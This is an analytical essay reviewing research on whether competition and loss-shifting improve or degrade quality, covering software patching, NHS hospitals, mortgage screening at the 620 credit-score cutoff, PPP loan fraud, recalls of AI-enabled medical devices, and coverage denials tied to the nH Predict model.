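Competition often improves quality. Bennett and colleagues mention studies in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more goods in stock. The speed at which software makers fix security flaws is a measure of quality closer to safety. When someone discovers a flaw, the maker has to write a patch, an update that fixes it. Until then, attackers may be able to use the flaw, so faster patching usually means better protection.

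Products from different companies sometimes share a security flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of competition by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of companies. They found that companies patched a flaw sooner when rivals shared it, and also when companies in other markets did.

An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), separated two reasons companies released patches sooner. Customers can compare companies that sell similar products and punish the slow ones, which brought patches forward by 52 days on average. The first company to patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against the others. This threat brought patches forward by about 24 days.

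The main doubt is whether flaws shared by many products are comparable to other flaws. A shared flaw may attract more publicity and more attackers, which would make companies patch it faster even without rivals. Speed is also only one part of quality, since a company can release a patch sooner by testing it less.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found instead that web browser publishers patched flaws about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. The study covers 586 cases between 2007 and 2016 in which a publisher learned of a flaw and patched it, after about 100 days on average. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, again found that market concentration can speed up patching, using data from 2009 to 2018.

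Browsers are free, so publishers can't compete on price. They earn money from their users' web traffic. Jo explains the result with a model in which *n* publishers each choose a level of security *s*, and users divide themselves among the browsers according to how secure each is compared with the rest. A publisher earns *a* per user and pays *φs*²/2 for security, and a share *B* of all users never switch. Each publisher then chooses

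*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*² × *a*/*φ*].

A monopolist spends nothing on security in this model, because its users have nowhere else to go. Security is highest with two publishers. It is 13% lower with four and 34% lower with eight, because the same improvement then wins over a smaller part of the market. Loyal users also reduce security, because a publisher keeps them whatever it does. Jo's data partly fit this last prediction. Browsers with at least 40% of the market were slower to patch, and having fewer rivals no longer made them faster, although only one of the two statistical methods gave a clear result.

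The evidence for the main finding is limited. Three-quarters of the cases involved Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The number of competitors was also the same for every browser at any given time and varied only between four and eight over the ten years. The study therefore largely compares different periods, and anything else that changed at Microsoft in those years could have affected the result. Jo allows for a steady trend but not for sudden changes.

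Jo found that publicity had a much larger effect, with publishers patching a flaw about 50 days sooner if the organisation that reported it made it public on schedule. Part of this difference may arise because a fast patch leads to timely disclosure, since these organisations can publish the details once a patch is available. Arora and colleagues' estimate of 24 days is less open to this objection.

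The two sets of results may be compatible. When several companies' products share a flaw and one company fixes it within a week, customers can see that the others are slow. But when a flaw affects only one browser, few users know how long its publisher has been aware of it. Without that comparison, another competitor gives the publisher little reason to hurry.

### Hospitals under two sets of rules

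In the 1990s, hospitals in England's National Health Service competed by negotiating prices with the local bodies that bought care for patients. In 2008, Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage reported that this competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals seem to have sacrificed quality of care to shorten waits because buyers could compare prices and waiting times more easily than survival rates.

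From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals had to compete for patients on something other than price. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found in 2013 that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, without an increase in spending.

Both studies compared hospitals that had many potential competitors with more isolated ones, before and after a change in the rules. This removes permanent differences between cities and rural areas, but not other changes that affected cities more. Another objection is that heart attack patients don't usually choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to a nearby one. Competition would save their lives only if competing for other patients improved the hospital as a whole, which is possible but a less direct explanation.

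It is also uncertain how much of the difference between the two periods comes from prices. By 2006, patients and their doctors had more information about hospital quality than buyers had in the 1990s, and fixed prices might have done less good without that information.

### What customers reward

The results look less contradictory when one considers who chose the provider and what they wanted from it.

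| | Who chooses | What wins their business | Who suffers from poor quality | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers | A pass | People who breathe the exhaust | More lenient tests |
| Bond ratings | Companies that borrow | A high rating | Investors | Higher and less accurate ratings, though researchers disagree |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists | Being first | Scientists who use the structure | Faster, less careful work |
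| Flaws shared by several companies | Software buyers | A patch as fast as a rival's | Software buyers | Faster patches |
| Flaws in browsers | Users | Speed, convenience and security | Users | Slower patches |
| Hospitals with negotiated prices | Local health bodies | Low prices and short waits | Patients | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| Hospitals with fixed prices | Patients and their doctors | Good treatment | Patients | Fewer deaths |

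In most of these cases, competition led providers to offer more of what their customers wanted and could observe. Safety improved when customers wanted it and could recognise it, as economic models of visible and hidden quality predict. Competition harmed safety when customers wanted something else, such as a passing result, or could see only the price and the waiting time.

Fixing prices isn't enough to protect quality. New York fixed the price of emissions tests and England fixed hospital prices, and competition seems to have made the tests worse and the hospitals better. A firm that can't cut its price has to offer customers something else they value. Bennett and colleagues warn that fixing a low price can remove legitimate ways to compete and leave firms with illegal ones.

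A handful of cases can't establish such a pattern, and some of them fit it poorly. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a protein structure, yet competition still seems to have lowered them. Making quality visible evidently doesn't prevent corner-cutting when the reward depends mainly on being first. The same could apply to an AI model with public test results, if customers care more about getting it a few months earlier than about how well it tests.

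Browsers are harder to explain because their users both choose the product and suffer if it is insecure, so competition should have made patches faster. A reasonable explanation is that users can't see how long a patch took. But if researchers decide whether quality was visible by checking whether competition improved it, this explanation can fit any result. A proper test would measure what customers know before looking at the effect of competition.

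Becker and Milbourn mention two further cases. Competition has had good effects among stock analysts, which fits the pattern because the investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly. A second agency's entry also improved the ratings of insurance companies. But if insurers pay for their own ratings, as bond issuers do, the pattern would predict that a second agency would make the ratings worse.

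One possible explanation is that the first competitor helps and later ones do harm. Becker and Milbourn suspect that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition, and in Jo's model security is highest with two firms. But among New York's garages, the first rival did the most harm. When customers want leniency, even one competitor may be enough to make a firm offer it.

The effect of competition on automated decisions depends partly on who selects the system and what they can find out about it. A bank that buys credit scores learns which of its borrowers default, but it can't learn which refused applicants would have repaid unless another lender accepts them and shares the result. Competition between scoring companies should therefore do less to correct scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

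A firm that hires someone to test its model for errors or bias is in a similar position to the plants in Gujarat, as are AI developers that select their own outside evaluators. If the firm wants a favourable report, having more testers to choose from could make it easier to find a lenient one. Licensing more testers would then do little to improve the tests unless someone other than the firm chose the tester.

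## Automated lending in mortgages and pandemic relief

A lender has less reason to check applicants if it can pass its losses on, either by selling the loans to investors or by lending under a government guarantee. Lenders in the United States did both on a large scale, selling mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis and making guaranteed emergency loans to businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both cases, credit scores or software took over much of the checking.

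### The cutoff at 620

American mortgage lenders have relied on the FICO score since the mid-1990s. A learned model calculates the score from a person's credit history, without using income or savings. The score ranks people by how likely they are to miss a payment or go bankrupt in the next two years. Most scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

Lenders often sell their mortgages to companies that pool them and sell claims on the pool to investors, which is called securitization. In the 1990s, the two largest buyers, the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told lenders that a credit score below 620 indicated high risk. Investment banks and hedge funds later did most of the buying in the subprime market, which serves riskier borrowers. The share of subprime lending that was securitized grew from less than 30% in 1995 to more than 80%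 in 2006.

In the working paper *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007, final version 2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues argue that these private investors followed the 620 rule. A loan to someone with a score of 621 was therefore easier to sell than one to someone with 619, although the two borrowers were almost equally risky. If the loans above the cutoff turned out worse, lenders had probably checked them less.

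Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, but not whether a loan officer had asked how secure the borrower's job was. Economists call facts that a lender can easily document and pass on hard information, and the rest soft information. A lender that expects to sell a loan has little reason to collect soft information, because it doesn't affect the loan's sale price.

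Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then sold. Among loans to borrowers who had not documented their income, more than twice as many went to people with credit scores just above 620 as to people just below. The borrowers just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average of about 5%. Interest rates and down payments were similar on both sides of the cutoff, so loan terms don't explain the difference.

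For borrowers who had fully documented their income, the cutoff was a credit score of 600. About twice as many loans had scores just above it as just below, but default rates hardly differed. This supports Keys and colleagues' explanation, since an interview adds less information when the file is already complete.

### Software with the same cutoff

Bubb and Kaufman offer a different explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (working paper 2011, final version 2014). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to review applicants with credit scores below 620 more carefully, and built the cutoff into the underwriting software that most lenders used. If the software approved an application, the lender usually granted the loan without further checks. Otherwise, an employee collected more information and sometimes interviewed the applicant.

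An applicant with a score of 620 was therefore more likely to get a loan without human review than one with 619, even if the lender meant to keep the loan. Some lenders stated the rule publicly. Advantage Mortgage promised on its website that "all loans with credit scores below 620 require a second level review", as quoted by Keys and colleagues.

A made-up example shows how such a rule produces a jump in defaults even when the lender sells no loans. Suppose a lender makes loans of $100,000, and borrowers who default repay nothing. Investigating an applicant costs $1,000 and catches one in five of those who would default. If 100 applicants each have a 5% risk of default, investigating them all costs $100,000 and saves $100,000 by catching one of the five future defaulters. The lender therefore investigates applicants whose risk is above 5% and approves safer ones automatically. Among loans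 to applicants just above 5% risk, about 4% will default, because the investigation has removed some bad ones, compared with 5% among loans to applicants just below it. The safer applicants default about a quarter more often, although the lender bears every loss itself.

In the same example, selling loans can make the lender less careful. It investigates only applicants with a risk above 10% if it bears half of each loss, and nobody if it bears 5%. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders or securitizers to keep a 5% stake in the mortgages they sell, which would achieve nothing in this example. But real lenders also have to keep their buyers. Buyers audited loans, made lenders take back bad ones and could stop dealing with a careless lender, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007.

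Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only sold loans, so they could count these loans but not calculate the share. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%, but the share that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points.

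Keys and colleagues also tested their explanation with laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which made investors reluctant to buy loans from those states. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 almost disappeared, and borrowers above the cutoff defaulted less than those below it. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have reduced defaults even if no lender had cared about selling its loans. They found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

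In the later *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, which also covered loans kept by banks, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) again found that selling loans affected lenders' checks on subprime borrowers with little documentation. Both the share sold and the time a sale took seemed to matter. Researchers disagree about whether private investors and the two government-sponsored companies bought in separate markets. If they did, combining their purchases could hide a jump in sales to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, which suggests that the markets overlapped.

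Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cutoff. The software explains why lenders checked applicants differently at 620, so the jump in defaults there doesn't measure how much selling the loans contributed. The jump does suggest that human review prevented some defaults, since defaults rose by about a seventh where lenders did less review. Selling loans may still have made lenders careless elsewhere, but evidence from the cutoff can't confirm that or rule it out.

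### A model that stops working when lenders rely on it

Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many borrowers in a pool would default. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, working paper 2009, final version 2015) argues that these models failed partly because lenders changed their behaviour once they could sell loans on the basis of hard information alone.

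Suppose 1,000 people with the same low credit score and the same down payment apply for a mortgage, and 200 of them would default. Loan officers interview everyone and turn away 150 of the 200. The lender makes 850 loans and 50 default, or 5.9%. A model fitted to these records will predict a 5.9% default rate for people with this score, because its data contain the score but not the interviews.

Investors trust the prediction and pay for the loans accordingly. The lender can now sell every loan, so it stops interviewing and lends to all 1,000 applicants. This time 200 default, or 20%, although the applicants and their scores are the same. If an interview costs $100 and the lender earns $2,000 on each loan it sells, ending the interviews makes it $400,000 better off. It saves $100,000 on interviews and earns $300,000 from the 150 people it would have refused.

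Refitting the model to the new loans would correct the prediction after a year or two, once enough borrowers had defaulted, but it would not bring back the interviews. Investors would pay less for loans to people with this score, and the 800 who repay would probably face higher interest rates because of the 200 who don't. In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors foresee this and adjust their price from the start, but the lender still has no reason to interview anyone whose loan it is sure to sell.

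The data fit this account. In 1997, a borrower's credit score and the ratio of the loan to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were basing their rates on little else. Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of them, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did.

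Falling house prices can't explain the error on the 2004 loans, because average prices across the country were still higher two years later. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all the earlier loans. They then also gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. The table shows how far the predicted default rate fell below the actual rate, in percentage points.

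| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted model with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices therefore explain much, but not all, of the failure. From 2003 on, the errors were also larger for borrowers with little documentation, for whom soft information matters most. When Rajan and colleagues used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999, the average error was close to zero.

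Lenders' behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because models kept failing after private securitization had almost vanished. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016. Both the traditional statistical method and newer machine-learning methods could be very inaccurate at predicting defaults on loans from years other than those they were trained on, including loans made after 2008. Kiefer and Mayock think the main cause is the changing economy. For example, a small down payment is much riskier when house prices are about to fall than when they are about to rise.

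Training on loans from both good and bad years made the traditional models more stable but did little for the random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. If the economy changes after a lender replaces its loan officers with such a model, the lender may no longer employ anyone who would notice that its applicants don't resemble the ones in the data.

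### Emergency loans during the pandemic

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) provided $793 billion in loans to American businesses between April 2020 and May 2021. The government forgave the loans if businesses met conditions such as keeping workers on the payroll. Private lenders took the applications and paid out the money, and the government bore the loss if a loan went bad.

Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that lenders earned $38 billion in fees, which were up to 5% of most loans and a higher percentage of some small ones. Texas McCombs is the business school where two of the researchers who investigated the programme work. Suppose a lender earns a 5% fee on each $20,000 loan, a review costs $20, and one application in eight is fraudulent. The lender would then spend an average of $160 on reviews to find each fraudulent application, and would lose a $1,000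 fee by rejecting it. The government would save $20,000, but the lender would have no financial reason to look for fraud unless it feared prosecution or damage to its reputation.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared lenders that operate mainly online with traditional banks. They searched the public loan records for four main signs that a borrower had given false information:

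- The business was not registered.
- Several businesses at the same residential address had received loans.
- The pay per employee that the loan implied was unusually high for the industry and area.
- The borrower had reported a very different number of jobs to another relief programme.

At least one of these signs appeared in 12% of all loans, worth $64 billion, and in 23% of loans from online lenders. Texas McCombs puts the online rate at three times the bank rate, which implies that about 8% of bank loans were suspicious. The size of the gap varies between accounts. In a 2021 draft of the study, the rates were 31% for online lenders and 11.6% for traditional banks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Griffin (2022), in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, told a congressional subcommittee that online lenders' loans were 6.5 times as likely to be fraudulent.

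Future Nexus, a trade publication, objected that such indicators don't prove fraud. Griffin agrees that a single indicator proves nothing, but other evidence also suggests fraud. The researchers found 938 loans in downtown Chicago for miscellaneous crop farming, each for exactly $20,000. Borrowers with suspicious loans were also more likely to have a felony record.

The problem grew as the emergency eased, so the need to lend quickly in the spring of 2020, when many businesses were close to failing, might excuse only some of it. Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme. Online lenders with many suspicious loans in the early rounds also lent more in the last one, and the suspicious share of their loans rose further. The four largest earned about $1 billion each in fees. The government forgave more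 than 90% of the suspicious loans, and by July 2022 it had prosecuted fewer than one in 10,000.

Kathryn Petralia, co-founder of the large online lender Kabbage, defended the company's speed. She told Morning Consult that its mandate was to get as much money to as many customers as possible, and that too many "gates" would have kept the money from people who needed help. More than 92% of Kabbage's loans were for less than $50,000.

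This defence has some merit. About one in four Black-owned businesses that sought these loans used an online lender, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Future Nexus cites. Large banks made more than 90% of their PPP loans to existing customers, compared with 30% for online lenders. A business without a bank relationship might have received nothing if online lenders had checked applications as slowly as a bank checks a new customer. The studies don't measure how many honest businesses a stricter process would have excluded, so they can't show how much checking would have been best.

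The banks' existing relationships also make the comparison less fair, because a bank already knew whether a customer of ten years had a real business. Griffin and colleagues still found higher rates among online lenders after adjusting for many characteristics of the loans and borrowers, but public records don't include everything a bank knows. Dishonest applicants may also have looked for the lenders with the weakest checks. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan later found in *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2024) that fraud spread between places with strong social ties, whose residents often used the same online lenders. Some of the increase in 2021 may therefore have come from people telling their friends which lender to use, rather than from a further decline in the lenders' checks.

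Square and Intuit, two established technology companies, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans in the programme, so lending online did not in itself lead to fraud. They collected fees under the same rules and government guarantee as Kabbage but, like the banks, had many existing customers and a reputation to protect. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument about reputation. They may also have found it easier to verify businesses whose card payments or accounts already passed through their software.

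### What rivals may have added

A lender that earns a fee on every loan and bears none of the loss has little reason to check applicants, even without competitors. It is an extreme case of the earlier firm that bears 10% of the harm. The studies of both episodes compare loans or lenders, but none varies the number of competitors, so they are better evidence about how bearing losses affects lenders' checks than about how competition does.

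Competition could still have made matters worse. PPP applicants could choose their lender and wanted approval, much as drivers in New York want their cars to pass emissions tests, and taxpayers suffered if the lender was careless. A lender that asked for more documents risked losing the applicant and the fee to one that didn't. Online lenders' share of PPP loans grew from less than 5% in the first round to more than 80% by May 2021. Overall checking could therefore have weakened even if no bank had lowered its standards, because customers moved to lenders that checked less. But many banks had already served their regular customers by then, so the remaining applicants may have had no other lender available.

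The argument that competition mattered in mortgage lending is mostly theoretical. Rajan and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Roman Inderst, in which a loan officer has to both find new borrowers and gather soft information about them. In the model, banks rely more on hard information when they compete harder. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and private investors also competed to buy subprime loans, so a lender could often try another buyer if one refused its loans.

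Competition among mortgage buyers also raised standards at least once. When Freddie Mac introduced credit score cutoffs in 1995, Fannie Mae began to receive loans that Freddie Mac had rejected, and it soon adopted the same cutoffs, according to an account that Bubb and Kaufman cite. It had to match them because it would have paid for the bad loans. In contrast, an online lender in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) could accept applicants whom a stricter bank had turned away and collect a fee for each.

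## Learned models in health care: device recalls and coverage denials

A health insurer can save money by wrongly refusing to pay for treatment, whereas a lender usually loses money on a bad loan. Medical device makers fall in between, since a recall costs them money but patients suffer from the fault. Public records show how often American companies recall devices that use learned models and how often insurers that use such models deny coverage. Because these records don't show how much competition each company faced, they support only cautious conclusions about the effect of competition.

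### Devices sold without a clinical trial

Nearly all medical devices that use AI reach American hospitals through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't have to test the device on patients first. Some manufacturers test their software on old patient data instead, and some report no clinical test at all.

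In August 2025, Lee, Kramer and colleagues reported in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 such devices, or 6.3%. A recall can mean withdrawing a device or only correcting it, for example with new software. The 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, because the researchers counted a device each time it appeared in a recall. In 109 of the 182, the problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

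Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices with 510(k) clearance. The devices' age could explain part of this, because a device cleared in 2023 has not had time for a late recall. But an analysis that allows for age estimates that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about 40% of first recalls in the five years still come in the first.

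Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (a test on patients or their data). They adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The validation data come from the FDA's public summaries, so a device counts as untested if its manufacturer tested it but left the test out of the summary.

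A 2026 analysis of 903 AI devices found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of those within 458 days of authorization. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than devices with published studies, but the range of uncertainty ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. Devices without this information are probably recalled more often, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how much more often.

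### Why public companies have more recalls

Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange made about half of the 950 devices but had nearly all the recalls.

| | Publicly traded companies | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 950 devices | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Share of the 182 recalls | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Share of all recalled units | 98.7% | 1.3% |

This is about 33 recalls per 100 devices for public companies and 3 for the others. The gap is smaller when each device counts only once. After adjustments similar to those before, a public company's device had 5.9 times the odds of any recall (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6).

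Among recalled devices, clinical validation was missing for 40% of those from private companies, 77.7% of those from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public companies. These percentages exclude devices that were never recalled, so they do not show how common missing validation is among all devices from each type of company. Lee and colleagues call them shares of recalled devices in their text but shares of recalls in a chart. Private companies had at most 15 recalls, so their 40% represents six recalls or fewer.

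Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products faster. Larger sales could produce the same pattern, and the study didn't adjust for sales or company size. Suppose each unit in use has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing a certain fault. A manufacturer with 100 units in hospitals has a 1% chance of learning about the fault within a year, while one with 10,000 units has a 63% chance, even though their devices are equally faulty.

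Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints, so a small number of recalls can mean that nobody has looked for faults. Some recalls may have nothing to do with a learned model. Physical or biochemical hazards caused 27 of the recalls, and a company that builds whole scanners has more parts that can fail than one that sells only software.

Hurried launches would explain why the recalled products of public companies more often lacked validation, while sales alone would not. But the comparison relies on very few recalls by private companies, and a few devices with many recalls could dominate the public companies' figures. Private companies also have investors, who may be just as impatient. A better test of competition's effect would compare recalls per unit sold for similar devices that face more or fewer competitors.

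### How nH Predict estimates a patient's stay

The FDA doesn't evaluate the models insurers use when deciding what to pay for. The best known is nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for several insurers in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private companies insure people entitled to Medicare, the public insurance mainly for those over 65. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

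The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Many older patients go from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. Under traditional Medicare, a stay there cost about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with $1,907 for a month of nursing visits at home, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

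The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces 2023 articles in which Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT describe how the model works. It uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it predicted 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later decided she was entitled to payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

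Even an accurate estimate of the average stay is too short for many patients, because some recover more slowly than others of the same age with the same diagnosis. The harm depends on how freely staff can depart from the estimate. naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff had slightly more freedom, but 100 such patients could exceed their predictions by only 17 days in total, and one slow recovery could use up all of them. Employees who didn't comply risked losing their jobs, according to STAT in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

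A target like this also makes a model look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted date, the records will match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave. Defaults eventually exposed the errors of the mortgage lending models that Rajan and colleagues studied, but a database of lengths of stay doesn't show which stays ended too early. When Ross and Herman wrote, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs.

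UnitedHealth denies that the model decides coverage. naviHealth told STAT that the model is a guide to inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. UnitedHealth told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. But if staff had to follow the model's prediction almost to the day, the prediction in practice determined the decision, regardless of who signed it.

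### What the denial rates measure

Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve care before it begins. The Senate subcommittee obtained denial rates from the three largest insurers. The table shows UnitedHealthcare's rates.

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All facilities for care after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
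| All requests for any kind of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The 22.7% figure also covers facilities for intensive rehabilitation and for long-term acute care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) accepts a company declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either kind. The figure therefore doesn't measure the model's effect.

Even the rate for skilled nursing facilities counts refusals to admit patients, whereas most reporting on nH Predict concerns decisions to end a stay. STAT reported that the model also influenced admissions, and notes in a January 2022 naviHealth presentation describe staff using it to determine where a patient should go. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the model decided admissions.

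UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. Its denial rate for all these facilities was 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare. The increase came closer in time to the transfer of work to naviHealth than to the introduction of the model, although relaxed rules during the pandemic may have kept the 2020 rate low.

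Other software may have contributed to the increase in denials. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to reviewers. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, reviewers then worked faster and denied more requests, because they found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. If that explanation is correct, some of the additional denials corrected mistakes.

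Denials can also increase without a new model. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that included strategies for explaining denials to providers. The subcommittee could not determine how much Humana used automation.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives more recent figures. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of those they decided themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

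Out of 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients or providers appealed about 22 of these denials and won 21 times, and nobody re-examined the other 98. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95% success rate doesn't mean that 95% of all denials were mistakes. Insurers also have a reason to reverse denials on appeal, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Still, they reversed about one in six of all their denials.

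On July 14, 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that little seemed to have changed. The company denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022, although federal rules limiting insurers' use of their own criteria had taken effect in January 2024. The senators asked which predictive technologies the company uses, how it keeps them from unduly influencing clinicians, and whether a person still has to make every final denial. CVS and Humana also received letters, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

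### The lawsuit over who decided

In November 2023, plaintiffs including the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict. Their complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals succeed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The industry critic Wendell Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the "90% error rate" repeated on social media comes from the lawsuit and covers only the denials that patients challenged. Even if the allegation is correct, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would still know little about whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

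The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them, but allowed the breach-of-contract claims to continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a safety commitment in its insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If doctors merely signed decisions already determined by nH Predict, UnitedHealthcare followed the wording of its commitment but did less than patients could expect.

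In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents going back to 2017. They cover the purpose of nH Predict, the incentives for staff who recommend care, the work of the company's AI review board, and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or data. The documents could show whether managers were responding to rivals or simply wanted to spend less, which denial rates cannot show.

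The case is still at an early stage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence on whether they can sue on behalf of all affected members. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence concerning premiums. The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit.

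### What competition has to do with denials

Medicare Advantage insurers compete on premiums and on extra benefits such as dental care and gym membership. People can compare these before they enrol, but they can't compare how often each insurer refuses to cover a stay in a nursing facility, because insurers don't have to publish denial rates by type of care. Most people who need such a stay have had an unexpected fall or stroke, so they wouldn't have thought to ask about this when they enrolled.

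A made-up insurer illustrates why competition could increase denials. It has 100,000 members, and 3,000 a year request a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Raising its denial rate from 1.4% to 12.6%, as UnitedHealthcare did, adds 336 denials a year. If each of these patients gets a month of home visits instead, the insurer saves about $4.3 million before appeals, enough to cut premiums by $43 per member per year. Every member sees the lower premium, but few learn about the higher denial rate until they need care. A rival that denies fewer requests has to charge more or offer fewer extras.

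HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the three largest insurers refused both long-term acute care and inpatient rehabilitation more often than most of their peers. If competition were the main cause of denials, one might expect the opposite, since the largest insurers probably have less to fear from rivals. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, according to the senators' letter. For long-term acute care, the rates were 80% at CVS, 72% at Humana, 71% at UnitedHealth and 42% at the other 16, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

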